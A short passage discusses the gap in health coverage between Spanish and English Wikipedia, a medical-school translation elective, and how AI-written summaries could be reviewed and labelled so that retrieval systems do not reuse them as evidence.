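Health coverage is also much less thorough on Spanish Wikipedia than on English Wikipedia, according to *Implementing a Spanish Wikipedia elective for medical students* (McCarroll, 2026). Western Michigan University's medical school has students translate articles in the only course of its kind in the United States, but a few students a year cannot close the gap. Where a good English article exists, a model could translate it and a bilingual reviewer could compare the two versions line by line, which is easier than tracing a new article back to dozens of papers.

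The case for publishing AI-written summaries is strongest for pages that specialists use as a starting point and weakest for advice that a patient may follow without asking anyone. In both cases, an obscure topic makes a page more useful but its mistakes harder to correct, because the page may become the main result of the next search. RNAcentral's warning about AI-generated content helps visitors to the site. To stop errors from passing from one summary to the next, the page would also need a machine-readable label, and the builders of retrieval systems would have to use it to exclude AI-written summaries from the evidence for new ones.
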